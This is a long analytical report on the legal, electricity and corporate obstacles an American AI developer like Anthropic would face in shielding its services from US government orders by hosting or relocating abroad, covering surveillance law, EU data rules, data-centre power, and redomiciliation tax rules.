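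A foreigner's conversation with Claude passes through an American company, so the agencies could presumably collect it this way. Encrypted messaging services can avoid handing over readable messages because they hold only scrambled text. An AI developer would struggle to offer the same protection, because its model has to process the unscrambled text to answer a question.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, coincidentally the day of Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Surveillance has continued because existing directives to companies remain binding until they expire. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, says the directives will expire in March 2027, a year after the court last approved the procedures. When Yahoo refused to obey a directive during a similar gap in 2008, the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day and the court ruled against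 it.

In November 2026 the country's intelligence chiefs and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it in the annual defence bill. Civil liberties groups want agencies to obtain a warrant before searching the collected material for Americans' communications, a change that would not benefit foreign customers. If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a court order for each target once the current directives expire, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

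The government can use Section 702 to require a company to help it collect communications, but not to make a developer retrain a model or withdraw it from customers.

### Europe's blocking rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, restricts what companies may do with personal data. Under Article 48, a foreign order to hand over personal data "may only be recognised or enforceable" if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty under which two countries help each other's prosecutors. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, quotes this rule in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025).

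Article 48 allows some transfers of data in response to foreign orders. The law firm Hunton explains in *Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities* that a foreign order does not by itself give a company a legal reason to send the data. The company needs both a lawful basis for handling the data and a permitted ground for sending it abroad, and the regulators accept that it may sometimes have both without a treaty. A company that sends data without both risks a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

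The EU's Data Act of 2023 contains a similar rule for other data. Article 32, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 7 (Art. 32)*, requires cloud companies to take "all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures" against foreign government access that would conflict with European law. If no treaty covers a foreign order, a company may comply only if the order is specific and gives reasons, and a court in the foreign country can hear the company's objection and consider its duties under European law. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's telecoms regulator, helps companies that receive such orders get an official opinion on whether these conditions are met, according to its *International governmental access to data*.

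Article 32 of the EU Data Act comes closest to protecting model weights, which are mostly non-personal data, though some models can reproduce personal details from their training data. But it binds the cloud company that stores the weights, so the US government could avoid it by ordering Anthropic to download its own weights from Europe. The protection may also change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) sets them out line by line.

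An older European law, the EU's 1996 blocking statute, does address orders to withhold a service. It forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions laws, mainly those on Cuba and Iran. In 2018, after the United States restored sanctions, Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary ended its phone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that breaking the statute could make the termination void. However, it told the German court to consider how much the company stood to lose, and Deutsche Telekom earned about half its revenue in the United States.

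The EU blocking statute would not have helped European users of Fable 5 in June 2026. It covers only the US laws on its list, and the Commission would have to extend that list to cover export orders on AI models. Even then, the statute would bind European companies, not the American company that received the order.

### When two governments give opposite orders

Suppose a US court orders an American cloud company to hand over a German customer's files from a server in Frankfurt. The company's lawyers would first check whether the order is valid and try to have the investigators request the files from the customer instead. If that failed, they would ask for a narrower order.

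A cloud company could then ask the court to cancel or modify the order because it conflicts with foreign law. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* gives the company 14 days to do so. It can use this procedure only if the customer is neither an American nor a US resident, and if complying would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. The EU was still negotiating one in 2025, and without it the German customer's cloud company could not use the procedure.

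The company would have to rely on comity, the respect that courts show to other countries' laws. Inside Privacy's *Department of Justice Releases White Paper on CLOUD Act* reports that the Justice Department expects judges to weigh the interests of both countries. The CLOUD Act's own procedure lists other factors, including the penalties the company faces abroad, the importance of the evidence and the company's ties to the United States. An American company's close ties count against it. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that a French law against disclosure did not prevent US courts from ordering it.

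If the American judge insists, the company has to decide which law to break. An American company with most of its staff and assets at home will usually follow the US order. Contempt penalties in the United States can start within days, while a European investigation may take years. US secrecy orders can also stop the company from telling its customer, in which case a European regulator may never learn what happened.

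A company has even less room to object to an order to stop a service. The 14-day procedure covers only disclosure of communications, and the company breaks neither Article 48 nor Article 32 by switching off its own server. It may owe customers compensation, but European data law does not require it to keep the service running. The June order took Fable 5 offline three days after its release. In *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, Hogg (2026) then called this power to shut down a service an investment risk for Canadian provinces.

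### Microsoft in Paris and The Hague

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without France's consent. Carniaux said he could not, but added that it had never happened. He said Microsoft would resist requests it considered unfounded but had to obey valid ones.

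His answer accurately described the CLOUD Act. It gives no reason to think that Americans were routinely reading French government files, though outsiders cannot easily check his claim that this had never happened. The exchange shows that a large American company could not promise to refuse a US order, even though it had data centres in France and a strong commercial interest in reassuring the French state.

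In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American companies generally may not provide services to anyone under such sanctions. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

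Many Europeans concluded that Microsoft had cut off the court on Washington's orders. Microsoft denied ever stopping or suspending its services to the court, but acknowledged being in contact with court officials throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It is unclear who closed his account. The court may have closed it to protect everyone else's service, or Microsoft may have cut off Khan alone.

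On either account, Khan lost his email because of sanctions on him personally, and it made no difference where Microsoft kept his messages. The case involved no order to disclose data, so European privacy law could not have helped. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German alternative. Replacing a frontier model or its chips would take a developer longer than the few months a court needs to change its email provider.

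European sanctions can have the same effect. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft suspended its services to the company. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A lawsuit in the customer's own country may therefore help when the supplier has acted out of caution, but it would help much less if the supplier's home government had directly ordered the suspension.

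### What stronger arrangements block

American cloud companies have tried to reassure European customers with legal promises and locally run services. In April 2025, Microsoft promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud services, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026, with local subsidiaries and staff who live in the EU. These measures make an abrupt shutdown less likely, but the parent companies remain under US jurisdiction, so American courts can still demand data that those companies control.

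An AI developer could copy Microsoft's plan by leaving its weights with a European partner. It would have to do so before an export order arrived, and it would have to trust the partner to respect its limits on their use.

A locally owned operator offers more protection. France's cybersecurity agency awards its SecNumCloud certificate to cloud services that meet its security requirements, which since 2022 have included protection from non-European law. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU and keep customers' data there. Shareholders from outside the EU may own no more than 24 per cent of the provider individually and 39 per cent together. Outside suppliers must not be able to access customers' data.

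The certificate does not require European technology. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud software in France and obtained the certificate in December 2025. If Google cannot access S3NS's customer data, it cannot hand that data over, and S3NS can keep running for a while if Google leaves. But S3NS would eventually need software updates and replacement chips, which depend on American companies.

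If customers encrypt their stored files and keep the keys, a cloud company that receives a warrant can hand over only encrypted data. An AI model's weights are harder to protect while the model is running, because the chips need them in usable form. Some recent chips can keep weights encrypted in memory and decrypt them only inside the processor, after checking that the right software is running. This would help a developer guard its weights against the data centre's staff and the host government.

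Encrypting model weights does not protect a developer against its home government, which can order the developer to use its keys. Anthropic could give the keys to an independent trustee in Switzerland and argue that it no longer controlled the weights. But then it would need the trustee's agreement for routine work on its own model, and the US government could still forbid Anthropic's American staff from supporting the service. The trustee would need its own technical staff to keep the model running safely.

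Estonia has gone furthest in protecting data from a host government. Under a 2017 agreement, it keeps copies of essential state records, including its land and population registers, in a data centre in Luxembourg. Luxembourg treats the space much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter it or seize the equipment without Estonia's permission. Estonia, which suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, could use the copies to keep its government operating if an attack or invasion destroyed the government's computers at home.

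Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg protects its data from Luxembourg's authorities and leaves Estonia's own authorities in full control. A developer in a dispute with its home government needs protection from that government. If the United States set up a data embassy in Norway and Anthropic used it, Norway would cede some of its power over the site to Washington. A Saudi draft law published in April 2025 would let foreign states and companies set up similar zones, some under the guest country's law. For a developer seeking distance from its home government, a zone under that government's law would be worse than an ordinary lease.

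### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to reduce dependence on foreign cloud companies. It is not yet in force, because Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to it first (European Parliament, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026). Lawmakers were still working on it in November (Euronews, *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure*, 2026), and a briefing dated 18 November lists it as legislation in progress (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Cloud and AI development act*, 2026).

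The European Commission's proposal would create four levels of assurance for cloud services, according to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026). It would also give public bodies criteria for judging whether a service is sufficiently protected from foreign control. The proposal is also meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026).

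Some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, call the proposal discriminatory. But Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, think it will probably preserve the status quo because it treats dependence on foreign suppliers as a matter of information security. The Commission has indicated that only a small share of public-sector work may need the strictest level, according to Wired-Gov's *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package*.

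The sovereignty rules would offer a private developer little direct protection, because they concern what public bodies buy. They would not give Anthropic a right to keep serving Europeans after the US ordered it to stop. Anthropic might lose some government customers under the act, since an American developer could find it hard to qualify for the stricter levels. The indirect effect could be more useful, because if European governments spend more on locally owned clouds, a developer that wants a host outside US jurisdiction may eventually have more of them to choose from.

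### Operator, location and whose order prevails

A European operator with facilities in Europe can refuse a US demand more safely than Amazon or Microsoft can. This gives an American developer only limited protection, because the US government can make the demand of the developer directly, and the host government cannot protect Anthropic's directors in California from a US court.

The table shows whose order would probably prevail if the US and European governments disagreed. Courts have not ruled on most of these situations, particularly those involving model weights, so the entries are inferences from the laws and cases above. "Europe" means a country that applies the EU's data rules.

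| Operator and developer | Server | Customer data | Model weights | Keeping the service running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American operator, American developer | United States | US | US | US |
| American operator, American developer | Europe | US, with a risk of European fines | US | US can order it to stop |
| European operator, American developer | United States | US | US | US |
| European operator, American developer | Europe | US, if the developer can retrieve the data; otherwise probably Europe | US, through the developer | US can order the developer to stop |
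| American operator, European developer | Europe | US, if the operator can read the data | Disputed; Europe has a stronger case if only the developer holds the keys | US can order the operator to stop |
| European operator and developer, neither with US business or staff | Europe | Europe | Europe | Europe, until the operator needs new chips |

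## Electricity, permits and the time needed to rebuild abroad

A developer with a willing host government and a supply of chips would still need electricity to run the chips. The June export order took two of Anthropic's models offline within hours. Replacing the company's American data centres would take years, mainly because large amounts of power are hard to get quickly.

### The steps before a data centre has power

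Time to power is the time from choosing a data-centre site to having electricity for its full load. Several steps run in parallel, so the slowest usually determines how long it takes.

The developer, or a partner, first finds land near a high-voltage line or a power station and asks the grid operator for a connection. The operator studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load. If they can't, the applicant waits for new ones. In its 2025 report on energy and AI, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, while a data centre takes two or three. Planning consent may take a few months in a municipality that wants the project, or several years if neighbours appeal.

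Equipment shortages can also delay a new site. The IEA found in 2025 that buyers waited up to four years for large transformers, which convert the grid's high voltage to one the site can use. A developer can avoid some of the wait for a grid connection by generating its own electricity, but by late 2025 the makers of large gas turbines were quoting delivery dates around the end of the decade. Smaller turbines arrive sooner but burn more fuel for the same output.

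Construction can be quick once there is power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the first gigawatt-scale sites in the United States would take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. In 2024 xAI got the first chips at Colossus 1 running in 122 days because it used an empty factory in Memphis and brought in gas turbines on trailers.

Anthropic arranges its computing 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The company commits to buildings first and chooses the chips later. Forlini reports that under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land, power and buildings for dedicated sites and then manage them, while Anthropic pays rent. A developer moving abroad would therefore look for partners that already hold a grid connection, since a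 new applicant would start at the back of the queue.

### Tydal, a converted bitcoin mine

Anthropic's reported site in Norway is being built quickly because it already had electricity. The data centre at Tydal has operated since 2021, and Bitdeer bought it in 2024, according to Evertiq's *I norska Tydal bygger Bitdeer AI-datacenter för 45 miljarder* (2026). In a press release carried by Quiver Quantitative (2026), Bitdeer announced a contract with a Norwegian construction firm on 30 March 2026. The first phase was scheduled to start up at the end of 2026 and the second in the first quarter of 2027. If Bitdeer keeps to that schedule, converting the data centre for AI will take about a year.

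The companies have confirmed the project but not the tenant. Bitdeer's law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, describes a 16-year, $4.7 billion lease for a site that will support "a leading AI lab". Bloomberg reported that Anthropic is the customer, but neither Volta nor Anthropic had confirmed this when Wowtale's *Volta Announces $10B AI Infrastructure Deal, Reportedly With Anthropic* (2026) appeared in August.

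Volta is a weak point in the arrangement. Two former executives of the investment firm Brookfield founded it in early 2026, and it works from London, Palo Alto and New York. Bitdeer is the Singaporean company in the arrangement. Stanciuc (2026), in *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout*, reported that JPMorgan was still sounding out lenders in late August. She also points out that Volta cannot leave its lease for ten years while its customer has signed for only six, a mismatch that lenders will notice. JPMorgan, several of Volta's investors and the suppliers of the chips and servers are all American, so the US government could put pressure on any of them without asking Norway.

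Published figures for the site's power demand differ because they cover different parts of it. The computing equipment will draw 121 megawatts, and cooling and other overheads add about a tenth, for a total of 133. Haakon Bryhni, who chairs the board of the Norwegian subsidiary, told Swedish television that the data centre would draw 180 megawatts, about half as much as the city of Trondheim. His figure equals the 133 megawatts plus the 47 that Bitdeer plans to add in further halls.

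### What a gigawatt would cost

Dividing the price of the Norwegian deal by its capacity and length gives the cost of one megawatt for one year:

$10 billion ÷ (133 MW × 6 years) ≈ $12.5 million

At that rate, a gigawatt would cost about $12.5 billion a year. The table repeats the calculation for the computing equipment alone and for Anthropic's $45 billion deal with Nscale in West Virginia.

| Site | Capacity used in the calculation | Cost per megawatt-year | Yearly bill for 1 GW |
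|---|---|---|---|
| Tydal, Norway | 133 MW, with cooling | $12.5 million | $12.5 billion |
| Tydal, Norway | 121 MW, computing equipment only | $13.8 million | $13.8 billion |
| Mason County, West Virginia | 460 MW | $16.3 million | $16.3 billion |

West Virginia appears 30 per cent more expensive than Norway, but the two prices may not be comparable. ITPro describes the 460 megawatts as capacity in Nvidia chips, while Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bloomberg*, a Norwegian news item on the same deal, describes them as electricity. If the 460 megawatts cover only computing equipment, they should be compared with the 121 megawatts at Tydal, which reduces the gap to 18 per cent. The West Virginia capacity also becomes available up to a year later. Both sites will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, but the contracts are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether each price includes electricity, networking and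 technical support.

Cheap hydropower would explain little of the difference. A megawatt of demand running all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, which at an assumed price of $60 each would cost about $0.5 million, or 4 per cent of the Norwegian price. Most of the rest presumably pays for chips, buildings and financing. A developer choosing a host should therefore care more about how soon it can get enough electricity than about the price of that electricity.

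### How much there is to replace

Anthropic's largest deals are on another scale. Anthropic says its agreement with Amazon secures up to 5 gigawatts. Broadcom's lawyers put the capacity that Anthropic will get through Broadcom at about 3.5 gigawatts, in Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Advises Broadcom on 3.5GW TPU-Based AI Compute Collaboration* (2026). The two deals come to 8.5 gigawatts, and Tydal's 133 megawatts equal 1.6 per cent of that. Anthropic would need 64 sites like Tydal to match them. (Counting the full 5 gigawatts that Anthropic has agreed with Google and Broadcom, Tydal's share falls to 1.3 per cent.)

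At Tydal's price, 8.5 gigawatts would cost about $107 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, equivalent to about $46 billion a year. A bigger order would probably get a lower price, and revenue is growing fast, but Anthropic would still have to pay for its existing contracts, because moving abroad would not cancel them. Some of its power and data-centre contracts run for 20 years, and Global Data Center Hub found that by the end of June the company had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

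Most of the 8.5 gigawatts does not exist yet, so a company leaving quickly would have less to replace. Anthropic expected nearly a gigawatt from Amazon by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that another gigawatt was coming online that year under an earlier agreement with Google. Replacing just those two gigawatts would take 15 sites the size of Tydal, and few old bitcoin mines have as much power as Tydal.

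### Six possible hosts

The comparison below relies mainly on figures that national grid operators, regulators and companies published between 2024 and early 2026. Some queues will have changed since.

| Host | Spare electricity | Grid connection | Planning and permission | Large AI site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Exported about 18 TWh more than it imported in 2024 | Grid operator reserves capacity for mature projects; many areas are full | Municipal zoning, with national licences for major power lines | Tydal, 121 MW of computing when complete |
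| United Kingdom | Net importer, with surplus wind power in Scotland at times | 125 GW of demand in the queue in mid-2025 | Local councils or a national process; "AI Growth Zones" get help with power | Isambard-AI in Bristol, about 5 MW |
| France | Record net exports of about 89 TWh in 2024 | Fast track of three to four years at selected sites | Local and environmental permits; government offers prepared sites | Mistral's site south of Paris, 44 MW, planned for 2026 |
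| Ireland | Data centres already used 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024 | Near-freeze around Dublin, eased by new rules in December 2025 | New data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand | Large cloud campuses, none known to be dedicated to frontier AI |
| Canada | Large hydropower base, but drought has cut exports | Alberta limited new large users to 1.2 GW in total until 2028 | Provinces ration power; Quebec approves each new user above 5 MW | QScale's campus near Quebec City, designed for 142 MW |
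| United Arab Emirates | Gas, nuclear and solar; the state can build more for a chosen project | No public queue | Abu Dhabi's government decides | Stargate UAE, first 200 MW planned for 2026 |

Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026) reports that Tydal should become Norway's largest operating AI data centre when finished. The US gigawatt sites that Epoch AI tracks would be several times larger than any site in the table except Stargate UAE, which its developers plan to expand to a gigawatt.

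Two gigawatts running all year use about 17.5 terawatt-hours (TWh), nearly as much as Norway's net electricity exports in 2024. Norwegian voters already argue about high electricity prices, and a quarrel over EU energy rules broke up the governing coalition in January 2025. The data centre has met little difficulty in Tydal, which has 770 inhabitants and expects more than 100 permanent jobs from it. One of Tydal's leading politicians told Swedish television that a remote municipality usually has to offer businesses support, but here it was the other way round. A national government would probably be less willing to give nearly all of its surplus to one American company.

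France is the strongest European candidate for a gigawatt. The full 8.5 gigawatts would use 74 TWh a year, most of France's 2024 surplus. The same load would exceed Ireland's record demand of about 6 gigawatts. In early 2026, British regulators counted about 140 data-centre proposals seeking 50 gigawatts, more than the country's peak demand. Many projects in Britain's grid-connection queue are speculative, and regulators are trying to remove them.

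The Emirates could probably build fastest, because the same government controls the land, the utilities and much of the money. But the chips would need a US licence, so a developer in a dispute with the US government could hardly count on getting them. Physical attack is also a risk, since Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres there in March 2026.

With luck, a developer could have about a hundred megawatts abroad within a year by converting a site that already has power. A gigawatt would more likely take three or four years, and several gigawatts would probably take until the 2030s.

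### Serving customers and training models

A developer can move its work in stages. Serving customers is the easier part to split across sites, because one rack of chips, or a few, can hold a copy of a large model and answer requests without contacting any other site. Distance adds a fraction of a second to an answer that may take many seconds to write. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon already includes more capacity for this work in Asia and Europe. According to Digi.no, the customer at Tydal will sell AI services to Europe.

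Training is harder to divide because the chips have to keep their copies of the model in sync. In the usual method, each group of chips processes its own batch of data, calculates how the weights should change and shares the result with the other groups before the next step. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, requires exchanging about 2 terabytes at every step. Sending that would take almost half an hour at 10 gigabits a second. A connection of 10 terabits a second would cut the time to less than two seconds, but few places have connections that fast between data centres.

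Developers can reduce this traffic by compressing the updates or letting sites work longer between exchanges. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centres. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about two dozen sites, linked by a purpose-built network thousands of kilometres long. The obstacle would be the time and permits needed to build it. Some of the newer training is also easy to split between sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from its successes, and different sites can generate those attempts.

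The simplest way to train a frontier model is still to use one large site, or a few connected by very fast links. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs then used 100 to 150 megawatts and would need 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028. Tydal would have enough power for a leading training run of 2025, but by the time it opens, frontier runs will need more than it can supply.

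If Anthropic lost its American capacity, it could keep serving some customers from Europe, but it would need much longer to train a competitive successor model there. The European service would still be subject to US orders.

### Power and permits as pressure at home

The same dependence on electricity lets American officials put pressure on a developer that stays. They can take longer over an application without mentioning the developer's safety policy.

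The federal government has limited direct power over private data centres, because states and counties issue most of the permits. It has more power over projects that use federal land or affect protected wetlands. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up approvals for data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, and to make federal land available. Officials could exclude a disfavoured company's projects from the faster approvals. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to take charge of connecting large users to the transmission grid, which states had mostly handled. That would give a federal agency more control over when a new site gets power.

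In August 2025 the Interior Department cited national security to halt Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island, even though it was about 80 per cent complete. A federal judge let work resume a month later. The developer had built on a federal lease, which gave officials more control than they would have over a data centre on private land. Courts can act quickly against such an order, but even a month's delay on a gigawatt site could cost its tenant about a billion dollars' worth of computing at Tydal's price.

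States can act more directly. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets its grid operator cut off large new users, including data centres, during a power emergency. By February 2026, legislators in at least six states had proposed pausing new data centres. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it. Worries about electricity bills, water and noise prompted these measures, which apply to developers regardless of their safety policies.

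Local opposition has stopped more projects than state law has. Data Center Watch, which tracks disputes over data centres, found that $98 billion worth of projects were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Tucson's city council unanimously rejected one large proposal that August. West Virginia, by contrast, has limited local governments' power to stop data centres that the state has certified, so a site such as Nscale's depends more on the state government.

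Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic has promised to cover any rise in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause, including the cost of the grid equipment they need. The promise may reduce opposition, but the company cannot know in advance how much it will cost. Some of its planned sites will generate their own power from natural gas, so they will depend less on the grid but will need air pollution permits, which state or local agencies usually issue under federal rules.

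xAI, one of Anthropic's current suppliers, has already had trouble over such a permit. Environmental groups accused it of running dozens of gas turbines without permission at Colossus 1 in Memphis, which Anthropic now rents. The county health department approved 15 of them in July 2025, and opponents appealed.

No agency is known to have delayed a permit because of Anthropic's safety policies. Delaying permits would be a poorly targeted way to pressure Anthropic, since it would first hurt the landlord, the utility and the construction workers, and often other tenants. It would also have little effect on data centres already running. But it could hold up sites not yet built, and Anthropic (2026) says the "vast majority" of its new capacity from Google and Broadcom will be in the United States.

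## Moving the company and the terms of a new host

If Anthropic rented all its servers abroad, it would still be an American company, and the US government could order it to switch them off. In 2026 officials in London and Vienna invited part or all of the company to Europe.

### The British and Austrian offers

Britain tried to attract Anthropic after the Pentagon blacklisted the company. Sadiq Khan, London's mayor, wrote to Amodei inviting Anthropic to the city, which he called a "steadfast" base, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. Civil servants, with the support of the prime minister's office, drafted proposals for a bigger London office and a second stock market listing there. PYMNTS's *UK Courts Anthropic Amid Transatlantic Tensions Over AI Policy* (2026) adds that one person familiar with the talks thought the second listing was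 unlikely. Neither proposal would have moved the company's legal seat, so Anthropic would have remained a Delaware corporation.

In April, Anthropic took 158,000 square feet of London offices, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is expanding its London office to 158,000 square feet* (2026). The space holds about 800 people, and Anthropic then had about 200 in Britain, some 60 of them researchers. Quinn's *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion* reports that Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the region, gave British customers and AI talent as the reasons. The new office is weak evidence that the British offer worked, because officials had planned to present their proposals to Amodei only in late May, and OpenAI was expanding in London too. When Anthropic sold shares in November, it listed them on Nasdaq.

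Austria went further after the June export order. On 28 June its government released a letter from Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty. Pröll asked the EU to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered legal certainty, market access and capital, but did not explain how the company could move, and he acknowledged that people would doubt it was possible, according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026).

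Pröll complained that the whole EU market had lost access overnight. Stanciuc (2026), in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, also describes a shutdown only outside the United States. The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had switched the two models off for Americans as well.

Two weeks before Pröll's letter, the Commission had said that it was studying the order's effects on European users and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. It also called the order another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen said the next day that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", as China Daily (2026) reported. She was asking Washington for cooperation, not asking Anthropic to move. There is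 no public sign that the Commission took up Pröll's idea, and the matter became less urgent when Lutnick withdrew the export order two days after the letter came out.

### Anthropic's response and the arguments over a move

Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment on the Austrian proposal, and is not known to have said it would consider leaving. At a European Parliament hearing on 14 July, Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, said the company would keep cooperating with the US government to find "a sustainable framework" for its customers. The committee had asked for Anthropic's head of public policy instead. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP, concluded that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

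Nitzberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* that Amodei published an essay on 30 November calling for significant federal regulation of AI. Anthropic is evidently trying to change the rules at home. Its silence about leaving is only weak evidence that it plans to stay, because a company that was also planning to leave would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

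Pröll argues that Anthropic should move because it puts safety before speed and would fit European values. In Europe, he wrote, the company "would be set free". The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* calls the idea unrealistic, because the Trump administration would probably retaliate and because Anthropic is a patriotic company. The limit on surveillance protects only Americans, which gives the point about patriotism some support. The same article concedes that American developers need European revenue to pay for their data centres, which gives Europe a little leverage.

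Anthropic would also lose legal protection by leaving. Judge Lin ruled for the company partly because the government had punished it for its speech. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An American subsidiary would keep its own rights, but a parent company in Vienna could not bring the same claim about orders aimed at its work in Austria. Commerce could put a foreign parent on the Entity List. The president could also declare an emergency and freeze the parent's American assets under the main US sanctions law, which gives him much less power over an American company at home.

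### Who would decide

Under Delaware law, a company needs a board resolution and a majority of the voting power to move its legal seat abroad. Until 2022 it needed every shareholder's consent.

Anthropic's founders could win the shareholder vote on their own because a single share, known as Class F, gives them 50.1 per cent of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the seven co-founders hold it through a jointly owned company. Ordinary shareholders could decide the matter only if most of the founders could not agree, because the share would then vote in the same proportions as the public's shares.

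The board is a separate hurdle. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors and can remove them. Anthropic set up the Trust to help balance profit against the company's public purpose, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. Four of its five seats are filled. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank in Washington, Ben Bernanke once chaired the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs sits on a panel that advises the US government on national security. People with these careers might well hesitate to send a leading AI company abroad, though none is known to have commented on it. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, so the trustees might not be able to stop a move.

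Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must consider not only profit but also the people the company affects and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. If the directors believed that staying would force Anthropic to abandon its safety commitments, they could use this duty to justify an expensive move, but they could equally use it to justify staying close to the government with the most influence over AI. Shareholders with at least $2 million of stock can sue if they think the directors failed to weigh these interests properly.

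The November share sale added investors who would lose money if the company handled a move badly. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale and a concurrent private placement. Google put in about $10 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. Both also supply Anthropic's computing, and Google may still lend Anthropic another $10 billion if it meets certain conditions.

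### Moving the legal seat

Redomiciliation means moving a company's legal seat from one country to another. Anthropic could set up a new British company, for example, and have its shareholders swap their shares for shares in that company.

US tax law was once a reason to do this. In an inversion, an American company placed itself under a foreign parent to pay less tax, while its owners and business stayed where they were. Congress responded in 2004 with section 7874 of the tax code, whose effect depends on how much of the foreign company the old shareholders end up owning. The table shows how it would apply to a merger with an existing foreign firm, assuming that Anthropic is worth about $1.5 trillion, a rough figure based on its closing price of $88.91 on 20 November and about 17 billion shares.

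| Old shareholders' stake in the foreign company | US tax treatment | Value of the foreign partner |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent or more | The US taxes it as an American company | Up to about $375 billion |
| 60 to 80 per cent | It counts as foreign, but the US limits deductions against gains on assets moved out over ten years | About $375 billion to $1 trillion |
| Less than 60 per cent | Section 7874 does not apply | More than about $1 trillion |

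A new British company with no business of its own would fall in the first row, because Anthropic's shareholders would own all of it. The US would go on taxing it as before. That removes the benefit for a company that leaves to save tax, but Anthropic would be leaving for another reason and could keep paying. Section 7874 is therefore a smaller obstacle to a change of legal seat than it first appears.

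The tax bill could be much larger if the business actually moved. Section 7874 does not apply to a group that has at least a quarter each of its employees, payroll, tangible assets and income in its new home country, counting only income from customers there. Each country counts separately, so Anthropic could not combine French and German customers to meet the income test. With 800 people in London, it would pass the employee test only if it had no more than 3,200 worldwide.

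A company that met all these conditions would be subject to section 367, which taxes gains that would otherwise leave the country untaxed. If American shareholders swapped their shares for a majority of the foreign company, they would generally owe tax on their gains, which are very large for early investors in Anthropic. If the American company transferred its models and code to a foreign one in exchange for shares, section 367 would treat the transfer as a sale for yearly royalties, which the US would tax.

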